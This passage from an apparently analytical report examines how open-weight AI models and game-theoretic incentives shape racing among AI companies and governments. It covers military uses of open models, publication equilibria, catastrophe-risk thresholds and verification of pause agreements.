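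### States and armies that build on open models

Most states can't afford to enter the race soon because they lack the chips. Just Security cites an October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis that puts the United States' share of the world's high-end AI computing capacity at about 74% and China's at 14%. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that open models partly bypass the hardware barrier for countries with almost no such capacity, since a government can download a smaller version and adapt it on ordinary servers. A government that does this is using an open model instead of joining the race.

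Richer governments also build on foreign weights. Besides the Japanese and Singaporean models described earlier, Homeland Security News Wire names one from the Japanese company Abeja that was built on Alibaba's Qwen and funded by the same government programme as Rakuten's. These projects show that open weights make a national model cheaper, but not that the governments would otherwise have stayed out of the race or are now trying to reach the frontier.

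China is the best candidate for a state that open models have helped keep up. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, argues that China's open ecosystem lets it innovate close to the frontier despite a serious shortage of computing power. Developers had made more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen alone. In this account, Chinese companies learn from one another as well as from the American leaders, a kind of diffusion that Gan's equation leaves out. The account also differs from the commenter's story, in which a foreign release draws a government that had given up back into the race, because the companies publishing these models were already competing.

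In the best-known military case, researchers affiliated with the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, presented a model called ChatBIT in June 2024. RSIS's *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI* (2025) identifies it as based on Meta's Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters. The Japan Times (2024) reports that the researchers designed it to gather intelligence and support operational decisions. A model of that size was far from the frontier even then. The open weights gave the PLA a cheap tool but did not necessarily affect whether China would train frontier models.

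Chinese military users have since turned to domestic open models. The Decoder's *Reuters: Deepseek emerges as key AI partner* summarises an analysis of hundreds of papers, patents and procurement documents, including several army documents that specify DeepSeek. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed that their DeepSeek-based system could analyse 10,000 combat scenarios in 48 seconds, and said a conventional planning team would need 48 hours for the same task. An army that can get this from a free domestic model has less need for a foreign model, and perhaps less need for the best one.

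China's military can also learn from closed foreign models. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) reviews more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, and reports that military researchers had trained domestic systems on outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Cheung, in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, describes how members of a PLA unit distilled GPT-3.5 into smaller models that summarise code almost as well. He judges that distillation is important but not decisive for Chinese AI. He also warns that these papers take one or two years to appear, so they mostly describe work on models from 2023 and 2024, and the army's current systems may be considerably better.

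## Would companies slow down if all of them worked from one open frontier?

Suppose every AI company immediately published everything it learned. No company could then get ahead, and a company that sped up would also speed up its rivals. Gan finds in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that companies in this position would slow down to the pace they would choose jointly. This is a strong theoretical reason to think that openness could slow a race, but real releases fall well short of what the result requires.

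### A prize and a shared risk

The model covers the same period of progress as Gan's diffusion model, up to the point where AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Several companies go through this period at once, and each chooses a fixed share of its computing power to use for making its models more capable. Safety research always gets 5%, and the rest serves customers.

A company that finishes earlier has a better chance of winning a prize, which is commercial leadership. Each month of head start multiplies its odds against a rival by e^κ, where κ measures how much the market rewards being early. With κ = 0.075, a company a year ahead of two level rivals wins 55% of the time instead of a third. Every company also has a business that it keeps whether or not it wins. But a catastrophe at any company, such as losing control of an AI system, destroys the prize and all of the businesses.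 Company n's payoff is

U = (chance of no catastrophe) × e^(−rT) × (Πp + B)

Here T is the number of months the company takes, r is its monthly discount rate, Π is the value of the prize, p is the company's chance of winning it, and B is the value of its business.

Delay gives safety knowledge more time to build up, which protects all later models, but it also means that companies spend longer with each model while it is still dangerous. Gan measures the net effect as the value of a month, V, which is the amount by which one more month of delay reduces the cumulative hazard. (A cumulative hazard of H means a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H), so a hazard of 1.39 means 75%.) In the main scenario, V is higher when companies are going faster, so they slow down until V is too low to justify another month of delay.

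### What a month of delay costs

Suppose that there are N equally fast companies and that a common rule sets the speed for all of them. Another month of delay costs each company r, because its payoff comes later. Nobody's chance of winning changes. The rule should therefore keep slowing the companies as long as

V ≥ r

Now suppose that each company chooses its own speed but a lottery awards the prize. A company that takes another month still loses r. But it slows only its own research, which causes 1/N of the total hazard, so the hazard falls by only V/N. The other companies gain just as much from the lower risk, but the company ignores their gain. This is the hazard externality. The company accepts the delay only if V/N ≥ r, which means

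V ≥ Nr

If early arrival improves the chance of winning, the month also costs the company some of that chance. With equal companies, the loss is κ × (1/N) × (1 − 1/N). Multiplying this by the prize Π and dividing by the company's expected stake, Π/N + B, gives a proportional loss of κ(N − 1)π/N, where π = Π/(Π + NB) is the prize's share of everything the companies stand to gain. The company accepts the delay only if V/N is at least r plus this loss, or

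V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

In Gan's main scenario, N is 3, r is 0.25% and π is 0.5. A racing company that waits another month loses 0.25% from the delay and 2.5% from its lower chance of winning. It counts only a third of V, so it slows down only if V is at least 8.3%.

| | V needed to accept another month | Computing power for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
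| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| No contest | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |

The research shares differ far more than the lengths of the periods. This is because the companies' computing power doubles every six months, so even a tiny share eventually supports a lot of research. Halving the share from 50% to 25% lengthens the period only from 18 to 22.1 months.

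These figures describe a scenario and aren't estimates. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, assumed that racing companies spend half their computing power on capability research, and picked the κ that would make them choose that share. The calculation therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be to explain such a race, but it can't show that companies will race that fast.

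The contest and the hazard externality also amplify each other, so it's hard to say how much of the danger comes from each. Removing the contest first cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and a common rule. Removing the externality first cuts it to 33%, and removing the contest second closes the remaining 39% of the gap. The contest's share averages 65% across the two orders, or 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

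### One frontier for everyone

Immediate publication removes both forces. Suppose that three companies publish every finding at once, and one of them does enough extra research to have saved itself a month if it were working alone. It now brings everyone's arrival forward by a third of a month. The company gains r/3 and adds V/3 to the hazard, and its chance of winning stays at a third because its rivals arrive at the same time. It is therefore better off slowing down if V/3 ≥ r/3, or

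V ≥ r

This is the same condition as under the common rule. The company still bears only a third of the total harm from its research, but now it also gets only a third of the benefit. It therefore weighs the two as the whole industry would, even though it is no more considerate of its rivals than before.

In the model, research is free, and its only downside for a company is the added risk. If companies had to pay for research, each would prefer to leave it to the others, since it would get their findings anyway. They might then go even slower than under a common rule.

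Companies might also leave the market, which would slow research too, though for a reason unrelated to catastrophe. Multiplying Π and B by the same number doesn't change the pace in Gan's model, so the result holds even if a company's stake is small. But by Taylor's reasoning, customers who can use the shared frontier for free would pay little for any company's model, and Π and B could then become too small to cover the cost of staying in business.

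The shared frontier restrains companies only if they think going fast is dangerous. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 5%, V would be 0.31% a month when companies spend half of their computing power on capability research, which is only slightly above r. V at that level of spending is proportional to the cumulative hazard, so it would equal r if the chance of catastrophe at full speed were about 4%. Companies that put the chance below that would have no reason to spend less than half of their computing power on capability research, even if they published everything.

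### Why real releases fall short

Releasing a model's weights lets everyone use it but doesn't make the frontier open, because the developer may keep the methods and data it needs to build the next model. Gan's result depends on companies publishing their findings, and even developers of fully open models do that only once the model is finished.

Any delay in publishing gives the publisher a head start. With κ = 0.075, a four-month lead over two rivals who are level with each other raises a company's chance of winning from 33% to 40%. Slow publication might still help if it shortens leads. When Gan halves κ and keeps the companies' findings private, they take 29.4 months and the chance of catastrophe is 49%. This gives a rough idea of the effect a weaker contest could have without a shared frontier.

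Secrecy also makes it harder for companies to restrain each other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) analyse two companies that can either race or advance only as fast as safety research does. Each sees the other's progress only after a lag. A company that secretly speeds up can build a lead before its rival responds, and it keeps that lead even if both race afterwards.

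We can illustrate how much the lag matters by putting invented numbers into their formulas. Suppose companies discount profits at 10% a year, a year of full-speed research raises a company's profit by about 10% and lowers its rival's by about 6%, and safety advances at half of full speed. Once AI gets ahead of safety, there is a constant yearly risk of catastrophe.

| Yearly risk once AI is ahead of safety | Longest lag at which both can keep to the safe pace |
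|---|---|
| Below 2% | None |
| 2.2% | About 10 months |
| 3% | About 4.8 years |
| 5% or more | Any lag |

Publication would shorten the lag, but Fudenberg and Koh point out that an outside evaluator who reported on a company's internal models would too. The evaluator could tell rivals how far the company had got without revealing how it got there. This would give away less than publication, though it wouldn't create a shared frontier.

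Private research is a more serious problem for Gan's result, because companies are most tempted to hide findings when everyone else has slowed down. V is 0.25% a month at the pace of the common rule. A company that secretly gained a month on its rivals would raise its expected stake by 2.75% and add about 0.08% to the hazard, so its gain would be roughly 33 times its share of the harm.

*Racing to Release* (Liu, Kang and Yang, 2026) suggests that developers who start from the same open model may still hurry to be first. The paper covers 66,935 modified versions of open models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share them. Versions received fewer likes from users if they came out later, or in the same week as many others built on the same model. A month's delay was associated with about 3% fewer likes, after adjusting for downloads. However, likes measure attention rather than quality,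 and modifying a model is much cheaper than training one at the frontier.

Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from Gan. He argues that if everyone has the same algorithms, more developers will be close to the state of the art, separated mainly by their computing power and data. A leader that needed six months to make its system safe might then have to give up its lead to a less careful developer. In Gan's scenario, companies publish everything and have equal computing power, so none has a lead to give up. The disagreement depends on whether a company can get ahead by adding something private to what everyone knows. Bostrom imagines that it can, for example by finding one last insight and keeping it to itself.

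Partial openness could make the race worse by adding contenders. In the main version of Gan's model, two racing companies would spend 11% of their computing power on capability research, three would spend 50%, and four would spend 95%, the most they can. With four companies, the period lasts 14.6 months and the chance of catastrophe is 81%. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that the number of companies matters. Above a critical market size, the companies in its model race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

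### Foreign rivals

Gan's model leaves out foreign rivals, who could read whatever domestic companies publish. Suppose that three American companies share all their findings openly and a Chinese company reads them but publishes nothing. The Chinese company can add its own discoveries to theirs, so it can get ahead of them, but they can't get ahead of it. The American companies have little reason to hurry, while the Chinese company has as much reason as before and an easier way to keep up. Openness would then slow the race within the United States but intensify the one between the two countries. The same would happen if the countries were reversed, and many of the strongest open models are Chinese.

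The calm might not last, because the American companies could regain a lead only if they stopped publishing. A government that feared a decisive foreign lead would probably press them to stop. They could instead share findings only with one another, but they would have to prevent theft and leaks by staff. If they did this and acted as one company against a single foreign rival, Gan's figures for two racing companies would be a rough guide. The period would last 27.7 months, with a 53% chance of catastrophe. That is safer than a race among three companies but much more dangerous than a frontier that everyone shares.

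### Who would publish?

Gan asks what would happen if all companies published, but not whether they would want to. Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026) model that decision in *Why Open Source?* Each player has a position in the race, measured by its scientific progress. A player that opens its model gets help from the wider community, such as bug fixes, improvements and a reputation that attracts good staff. But its rivals also learn from the model. The player's payoff is its own position minus that of its best rival, so it opens its model if the community's help would raise its own position by more than the best rival's position would rise.

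Suppose company A is at 100, B is at 90 and C is at 60. Each would gain 5 points from the community's help if it opened its model. B would learn a lot from A's model, but A would learn very little from C's.

| Company | Gain to its best rival if it opens | Payoff if it stays closed | Payoff if it opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 10 | 3 |
| B | 6 | −10 | −11 |
| C | 1 | −40 | −36 |

C, the laggard, is the only company that opens its model. It does so because the leader has little to learn from it. The leader refuses because opening its own model would help B more than itself. This is a problem for the shared frontier, which depends most on the companies whose models others can learn the most from.

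A shared frontier would also be unstable. Suppose that A's model would help C by 20 points, B's would help C by 12, and C's would help B by 3. If all three publish, A is at 112 and B is at 110, so A's payoff is 2. If A closed its model, it would lose 5 points of help but deny B 12, and its payoff would rise to 9. B would also do slightly better by closing its model, so only C would keep publishing.

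The leader might agree to open a model partly, for example by releasing the weights without the data and methods. Suppose instead that A's model would help B by only 3 points but C by 40. If A opened it completely, C would rise to 100 and become A's best rival, and A's payoff would fall from 10 to 5. A would do best by opening it about 81% of the way, where C catches up with B and A's payoff is 11.6. Small changes in these gains can change who the best rival is, so the predictions depend heavily on numbers that nobody knows precisely.

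Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, used data from Hugging Face to estimate what owners of open models gain from openness. In their preliminary estimates, the short-term benefits cover less than half of the immediate costs. They attribute the rest to what owners later learn from developers who build on their models, which helps the owners improve the next generation. But their method infers this long-term value from the owners' choice of openness, so it would give much the same estimate for an owner that released a model for prestige. Jamison and Yu also cite work by Habibi which finds that the incentive to release may weaken as a model approaches the frontier, which is consistent with the leader's reluctance in the example.

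Mladenovic and colleagues' model includes neither catastrophe nor a choice of speed. Adding Gan's numbers can make the leader prefer a binding agreement to publish. Suppose a company's own business is worth 1, the prize is worth 3, and the leader expects to win with a probability of 55%. Its stake is then 1 + 0.55 × 3 = 2.65 if it survives. With a 75% chance of catastrophe, racing is worth about 0.66. The agreement lowers its stake to 2 but gives it a 94% chance of survival. After discounting for the extra 51 months, the agreement is worth about 1.66.

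If the chance of catastrophe in the race is only 25%, racing is worth about 1.99 to the leader and the agreement about 1.78, so the leader would refuse the agreement. Its willingness to publish therefore depends on how dangerous it thinks the race is. Even a leader that preferred the agreement would gain by secretly breaking it, unless someone could check its compliance.

### Are companies and countries the same kind of player?

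Mladenovic and colleagues call both companies and countries "AI development teams" and give them the same payoff, although a company's payoff may be proportional to its lead while a government may want a decisive lead. That difference mattered a great deal for upgrades, but it doesn't affect the decision to open a model. Opening a model carries no penalty in this game and its effects are certain, so any player that prefers a larger lead will open its model exactly when doing so increases its lead.

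A better objection is that companies and countries have different rivals. Suppose companies A and B are in one country and company C is in another, and each country's position is that of its best company. A's strongest rival is B, but its government's strongest rival is C. The government cares about what C learns from A's model, but not about what B learns, as long as B stays behind A.

| If A's model would help B by | and C by | A's lead over B would go from 10 to | The country's lead over C would go from 40 to |
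|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 20 | 3 | 25 |
| 12 | 3 | 3 | 42 |
| 3 | 20 | 12 | 25 |

In the top row, the government and A both want the model to stay closed. In the middle row, the government would like A to publish, but A refuses. In the bottom row, A wants to publish, but the government would want to stop it. A government and its leading company can disagree about a release even though both care only about their lead.

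Governments and companies also differ in how much revenue they would lose by publishing a model. In Taylor's market, a company that opens its best model can no longer charge for it, because customers can use the released version for free. Mladenovic and colleagues don't count that lost revenue, so their rule probably overstates how willing companies are to publish. A government that planned to give the model to its citizens anyway would lose no sales.

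A government that wants military power has a different reason to refuse to release the weights of its best model. A rival's army could use them at once, even if the rival's scientists learned little about building the next model. The payoff in *Why Open Source?* measures scientific progress, so it would suit a company or a state that mainly wanted to stay ahead in research, but it leaves out much of what a seller or an army would lose by publishing.

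## Does the danger of catastrophe restrain governments more than companies?

The danger of catastrophe should restrain governments more than companies, as long as governments fear catastrophe much more than losing to a rival. This is because a company can lose only what it is worth, while a government may also consider the lives of its citizens. But a government may fear subjugation almost as much as extinction, and it may then take risks that a cautious company would refuse.

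### What each has to lose

Suppose racing brings a 10% chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone. A company worth $1 trillion that considers only its own value has an expected loss of $100 billion, so it would race if success raised its value by more than about 11%. A government with 300 million citizens might value each life at $10 million. Its expected loss is $300 trillion, 3,000 times the company's, and no plausible economic gain could make up for that.

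A catastrophe would also kill the people who run the company, and if they took that into account, they would be far more cautious than a calculation of profit implies. Politicians may not weigh their citizens' lives as carefully as the calculation assumes. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) point out that the governing party in the United States also has to compete for re-election, so its short-term choices may go against the country's long-term interest.

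The calculation also leaves out what happens if the government holds back and its rival doesn't. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) imagine an American government that is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it, which would threaten human survival. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will go ahead and either lose control or gain a decisive military advantage. A government that considers a decisive Chinese advantage as bad as a loss of control goes ahead, because 10% is less than 20%.

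The physicist Arthur Compton took a very different view when his colleagues discussed whether the first atomic test might burn up the atmosphere. He said that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind. Most governments are probably somewhere in between. Let extinction count as a loss of 1 and subjugation as a loss of s, and suppose that China would lose control in 10% of the cases in which it built superintelligence. Going ahead then has an expected loss of 0.1, while holding back has an expected loss of

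0.2 × (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × s) = 0.02 + 0.18s

The government goes ahead if s is above about 0.44, that is, if it thinks subjugation is more than about 44% as bad as extinction.

Companies can be in a similar position. If a start-up will go bankrupt unless it wins, its shareholders lose their whole investment whether a rival beats it or a catastrophe destroys the market. Financially, s is 1 for them, so the danger hardly restrains them. An established company that would keep a profitable business after losing the race has more reason to be careful.

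Governments may also ignore harm abroad. The United States has about 4% of the world's population, so a government that counted only American lives would leave out about 96% of the deaths in a catastrophe that killed everyone. It would still have an excellent reason to prevent one. Ignoring harm abroad matters more for accidents that would mostly hurt other countries, because a government then faces the same hazard externality as a company. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) note in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* that one country may be better than another at shifting such risks elsewhere, which would change its strategy.

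### Survival and control

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan uses two numbers to describe what a state has at stake. Y is the value of survival without strategic control, and Z is the additional value of control. A catastrophe destroys both. Two states each choose whether to pause or race, and if they make the same choice, each expects half of the control. The model subtracts 0.8 from a state's payoff for racing and 0.2 for pausing.

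| What the state does | Chance of catastrophe | Payoff | If Y = 1 and Z = 4 | If Y = 4 and Z = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses, and so does its rival | 10% | 0.9(Y + Z/2) − 0.2 | 2.5 | 3.85 |
| Races while its rival pauses | 20% | 0.8(Y + Z) − 0.8 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Races, and so does its rival | 40% | 0.6(Y + Z/2) − 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| Pauses while its rival races | 20% | 0.8Y − 0.2 | 0.6 | 3.0 |

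Gan's weights, Y = 1 and Z = 4, produce a prisoner's dilemma. Racing raises a state's payoff from 2.5 to 3.2 if its rival pauses and from 0.6 to 1.0 if its rival races. Both states therefore race and get 1.0 each, although each would get 2.5 if both paused.

The last column, which isn't Gan's, swaps the two weights and keeps everything else the same. The state then does best by pausing, whatever its rival does, since 3.85 is more than 3.2 and 3.0 is more than 1.9. The risks are the same in both columns, so the danger alone doesn't determine whether a government holds back. Gan says no evidence guides the choice of Y or Z, and treats both as illustrations.

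The second result is also fragile. Against a rival that pauses, the state gains 0.65 by pausing too, but 0.6 of that is the money it saves by not racing, which might be trivial to a great power. If we ignore the costs, racing alone reduces the expected value of survival by 0.1Y and raises the expected value of control by 0.35Z, so the state keeps to a mutual pause only if Y is more than 3.5 times Z. The threshold is lower if the rival is already racing. Joining in would double the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 40% and win only half of the control, so the state stays out if Y is more than 1.5 times Z.

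A government whose Y is between 1.5 and 3.5 times its Z would race if its rival paused and pause if its rival raced. Game theorists call this chicken, after the contest in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Such a government has a reason to convince its rival that it will race no matter what. The danger could therefore make its public statements more aggressive, even though it would back down if its rival raced anyway.

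The same formulas can describe a company if Y is the business it keeps whatever happens and Z is the prize for winning. A large company with Y = 4 and Z = 1 would pause, while a government with Y = 1 and Z = 4 would race. Governments have a reason to value survival more than companies do, but they may also value control much more, and the choice to race or pause depends on the ratio between the two values.

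A better open model can change the ratio for a government. If it makes a lead less decisive, it lowers Z but does nothing to Y. With Y = 1 and Gan's other numbers, pausing becomes the best choice whatever the rival does once Z falls below 2, partly because racing still costs 0.8 and now wins less. For a company, the open model reduces the value of both its present business and the prize, so the ratio may not change at all. (An open model that spread dangerous capabilities would also raise the chances of catastrophe, which the calculation holds fixed.)

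Two governments may also weigh survival and control differently. Suppose that one has Y = 4 and Z = 1, and the other has Y = 1 and Z = 4. The danger restrains the first, which pauses whatever the second does. The second knows this and races, because it gets 3.2 by racing and 2.5 by pausing. It then gets all the control, and the chance of catastrophe is 20%, twice what it would be if both paused.

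### Does a second racer add to the danger?

Katzke and Futerman think a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. Each player prefers to cooperate if the other cooperates and to defect if the other defects, as in the earlier game where a rushed system endangered its own maker.

Their argument starts from the assumptions people use to justify racing. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, rivals would have a reason to attack the project before it was finished. A system powerful enough to defeat a superpower would also be extremely dangerous if its owner lost control of it. And the few people who controlled it could overthrow their own country's democracy. Companies don't usually have to worry about starting a war, so some of these dangers should weigh more heavily on a government.

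Katzke and Futerman give each state a payoff of 10 if both hold back, 1 if both race, 2 if it races alone and 0 if it holds back alone. (This takes the second number in each cell of their table as the row player's payoff. Normally the first number is the row player's, but then holding back would be best whatever the rival did, which contradicts their argument.) If a state thinks its rival will race with probability q, holding back is worth 10(1 − q) and racing is worth 2(1 − q) + q. Holding back is better as long as q is below 8/9, or about 89%, so a state should sometimes cooperate even if it thinks its rival will probably race.

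That tolerance comes from the payoff of 10 for mutual restraint, which is five times the payoff of 2 for winning alone. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, the state would race once it thought its rival was more than 50% likely to race. If mutual restraint were worth less than 2, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma. The table illustrates what follows if states agree about the danger, but it doesn't show that they do.

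With Gan's numbers, the type of game depends heavily on how dangerous it is for one state to race alone. If one state racing alone carries the same 40% chance of catastrophe as two, and the weights stay at Y = 1 and Z = 4, racing alone is worth 0.6 × 5 − 0.8 = 2.2, less than the 2.5 from a mutual pause. Pausing while the rival races is worth 0.4, still less than the 1.0 from racing too. The prisoner's dilemma has become a trust dilemma, although neither state cares more about survival than before. This change happens once the risk from a lone racer exceeds 34%.

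Abraham and colleagues, who work at RAND, assume that a single racer causes all of the danger. In their model, two countries develop artificial general intelligence either at a normal speed or at an accelerated one. If either accelerates, both pay the same expected cost of catastrophe, c. Let A be the payoff from getting there first, B the payoff from coming second, and x the chance that a country gets there first if only its rival accelerates. When both go at the normal speed, each has a 50% chance of being first. A country that accelerates alone gains

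(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c

For example, if being first is worth 10 more than being second and x is 30%, accelerating alone gains 0.2 × 10 = 2 before subtracting the cost of catastrophe. If c is below 2, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If c is above 2, going at the normal speed is an equilibrium too.

But if the rival accelerates, the country incurs c whatever it does, so in this model it always does better by accelerating too, however great the danger. In Gan's game, the danger can keep a country out of a race that its rival has begun, because staying out halves the chance of catastrophe. Gan's assumption seems more realistic if the danger comes from hurried work at each project, since two hurried projects can fail separately. The other model's assumption seems closer to the truth if the danger comes from the first superintelligence that anyone builds, because somebody will build it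 either way. Companies face the same uncertainty, and a company that thinks its rivals will take the risk anyway may use that belief as an excuse to race.

### How bad would a catastrophe have to be?

Roussel and colleagues calculate when two self-interested states would stop racing towards superintelligence. The answer depends on four variables: the capability gap between the states, the size of the winner's advantage, technological uncertainty, and the cost of an uncontrolled system. They measure this cost relative to the benefit of winning safely, so a cost of 2 means a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good. A state that races has a 15% risk of causing a catastrophe if it wins. A state that pauses has no such risk but is less likely to win.

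The states can end up in four situations, which the paper calls "worlds". In "Safe Harmony", both pause. In "Trust", either both pause or both race, depending on what each expects the other to do. In "Subversion", the leader pauses and the laggard races. In "Preemption", both race. The table applies the paper's formulas to a winner-take-all contest with little uncertainty about the technology. In the last column, the leader would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice.

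| Cost of catastrophe | Evenly matched states | One state far ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Both race |
| 2 | Both pause or both race | Leader pauses, laggard races |
| 5 | Both pause or both race | Both pause |
| 10 | Both pause | Both pause |

For evenly matched states, a mutual pause becomes stable once the cost reaches about 1.6, and at about 8.9, each state pauses even if its rival races. With more uncertainty about the technology, those thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners gives less of an advantage.

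These thresholds support the idea that danger restrains governments more than companies. A company worth $1 trillion that could gain another $2 trillion by winning safely has a cost of at most 0.5, since it can't lose more than it has, so it would race in every column. A government that counts its citizens' lives could easily have a cost above 10.

However, the model leaves out most of the fear of subjugation. A safe defeat gives a state a payoff of zero at worst, as if it had merely failed to win. If being dominated by a rival is instead as bad as winning safely is good, the threshold for a stable mutual pause between evenly matched states rises from 1.6 to 4.2, and the threshold for pausing even against a racing rival rises from 8.9 to 18.7. A government that fears both catastrophe and domination could therefore race where one that fears only catastrophe would stop.

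The 15% figure matters a lot too. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys, including data from more than 2,700 researchers, of whom about 38% to 51% saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster on this scale. That isn't an estimate of what a racing state would risk. If racing carried a risk of 5% instead, evenly matched states would need a cost of 2.9 for a stable mutual pause, and if it carried a risk of 30%, a cost of 0.6 would be enough. (The model also gives a riskier racer a bigger advantage over a cautious one, so these figures combine two effects.)

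A "pause" in this model is also much more attractive than a real moratorium, because when both states pause, one of them still wins and its superintelligence is perfectly safe. Both states would give up that benefit under a moratorium that left nobody with superintelligence. Each would then prefer the moratorium to racing alone only if the harm from catastrophe were above 0.85 / 0.15, or about 5.7.

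The paper argues that the perceived danger of catastrophe is rising, and cites open letters, opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023 and the creation of government AI safety institutes. This is decent evidence that governments have noticed the danger. But they can become more afraid of both catastrophe and their rivals at the same time, in which case a moratorium might be no closer. The paper is a preprint that hasn't been peer-reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence.

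### When profit is enough

Companies may restrain themselves even if they care only about money, because a catastrophe would end their profits. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two profit-maximising firms, whether this is enough to restrain them depends on the yearly risk of catastrophe once AI gets ahead of safety. In the earlier example based on their formulas, a year of full-speed research raised a firm's own profit by 10% and lowered its rival's by 6%, and safety advanced half as fast as full-speed research.

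If both firms race instead of pacing themselves to safety research, each gains an extra half-year of research every year, so its profit grows faster by 0.5 × (10% − 6%) = 2% a year. If the yearly risk is below 2%, the firms make more money by racing, even if each could be sure the other would slow down.

If the risk is between 2% and 5%, both firms would rather pace together. But a firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up 0.5 × 10% = 5% a year in growth to avoid a smaller risk. So both might race or both might pace, depending on what each expects the other to do. Above 5%, a firm that is ahead gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never will, so racing forever is no longer an equilibrium. These results all assume that neither firm cares about anyone's life.

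Even a high risk of catastrophe may not make companies slow down if their AI is already far more advanced than what they know how to make safe. Pausing would leave the AI dangerous until safety caught up, so the leader may prefer to keep racing and earn what it can before disaster strikes. The risk restrains companies most when their AI has not yet got that far ahead of safety.

Fudenberg and Koh say that firms would find it easier to pace if they counted any of the losses to society. Suppose an actor always considers a disaster ten times as bad as losing its own future profits. Each percentage point of risk then matters as much as ten did before, so the two thresholds fall from 2% and 5% to 0.2% and 0.5%. This is the case for expecting more restraint from governments, although it could also apply to a company whose owners cared about the rest of the world.

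They also think their results might apply to competition between the United States and China. If so, the rivalry would change the thresholds. Suppose each country's progress raises its own payoff by 10% but lowers its rival's by 9%. If both race, their payoffs grow only 0.5% a year faster than if both pace, so a risk above 0.5% is enough to make them prefer pacing together. But a country that slows down alone still gives up 5%. Strong rivalry therefore widens the range in which both countries would like to slow down but neither wants to go first. In that range, whether danger restrains them depends on whether they can trust or check each other.

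### Checking that the other side has stopped

In Gan's prisoner's dilemma, each state gains by secretly breaking a pause unless its rival is likely enough to find out in time to restart its own programme. Inspections don't have to be very reliable to deter cheating. A state that breaks the pause gets 3.2 if nobody notices and 1.0 if its rival responds, so a 32% chance of discovery reduces its expected payoff to the 2.5 it would get by complying. A state that cheated anyway would still have a 68% chance of going undetected.

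The longer a pause lasts, the less time inspectors have to discover cheating. Gan assumes that both countries keep adding computing power, so a country that starts cheating later can catch up faster. The follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 5.7 months after two years. Inspectors therefore have to check more often, and after about 19 months the inspections cost more than the states gain by cooperating. If the agreement also requires the follower to do as much safety research as the leader, and inspectors verify this, the pause is worth more and can last about 25 months. Gan chose the costs and payoffs as examples, so the 19 and 25 months aren't forecasts for a real treaty.

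The risk of discovery deters a state from cheating only if the other state would respond, and a strong fear of catastrophe can make the threat to respond hard to believe. For example, if the cautious government with Y = 4 and Z = 1 finds that its rival has broken the pause, it gets 3.0 by continuing to wait and only 1.9 by restarting. The rival knows that the government will wait, so even perfect inspections wouldn't deter it from cheating.

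Gan finds the same problem with the original weights when a race is extremely dangerous. In a scenario where racing from the start of the pause carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, the leader would rather wait than respond. Its threat becomes credible only after about six months, when safety research has made a race safer. By about month 10, inspections are too expensive, so the agreement could hold only during the four months in between. If the chance of catastrophe in a race is 28%, the leader would be willing to respond from the first day, but cooperation is worth so little that the states would stop paying for inspections almost immediately.

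## Do real companies and governments act as these payoffs predict?

The payoffs described so far imply different reactions to a better open model. This table sets out what each actor should do.

| Actor | Expected reaction when open models improve |
|---|---|
| Company that sells a closed model | Cut prices, keep its best weights private, and upgrade about as much as before unless an open model overtakes it |
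| Company that sells chips or cloud services | Support open models, because they bring in customers |
| Government that wants prosperity | Spread open models through the economy and pay for national ones mainly as insurance |
| Government that wants a decisive lead | Deny rivals chips and knowledge, keep the best weights private, and push for more or less training depending on how close it is to a decisive lead |

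Some of these predictions overlap. For example, a profit-seeking company and a government that wants a decisive lead would both keep their best weights private, so we can't tell from secrecy which payoff an actor has.

### Prices and spending after DeepSeek's R1

DeepSeek released its open reasoning model R1 on January 20, 2025. Eleven days later, OpenAI gave free ChatGPT users a reasoning model for the first time. In June it cut the price of o3, a stronger reasoning model, by 80%. Taylor's model predicts this kind of response. But OpenAI also faced competitors with closed models, and its running costs were falling, so R1 probably explains only part of these changes.

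Prices have kept falling. The average price of a paid token on OpenRouter fell by 83% between early January and mid-November 2026, according to figures in UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup* (2026). The number of paid tokens rose 44-fold and spending 7.6-fold. Customers moving to cheaper models can lower the average even if no seller cuts its price, and many seem to have moved. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) summarises a congressional report which found that 60% of American token requests on OpenRouter in August went to open models, most of them Chinese. American models could cost up to 30 times as much per token.

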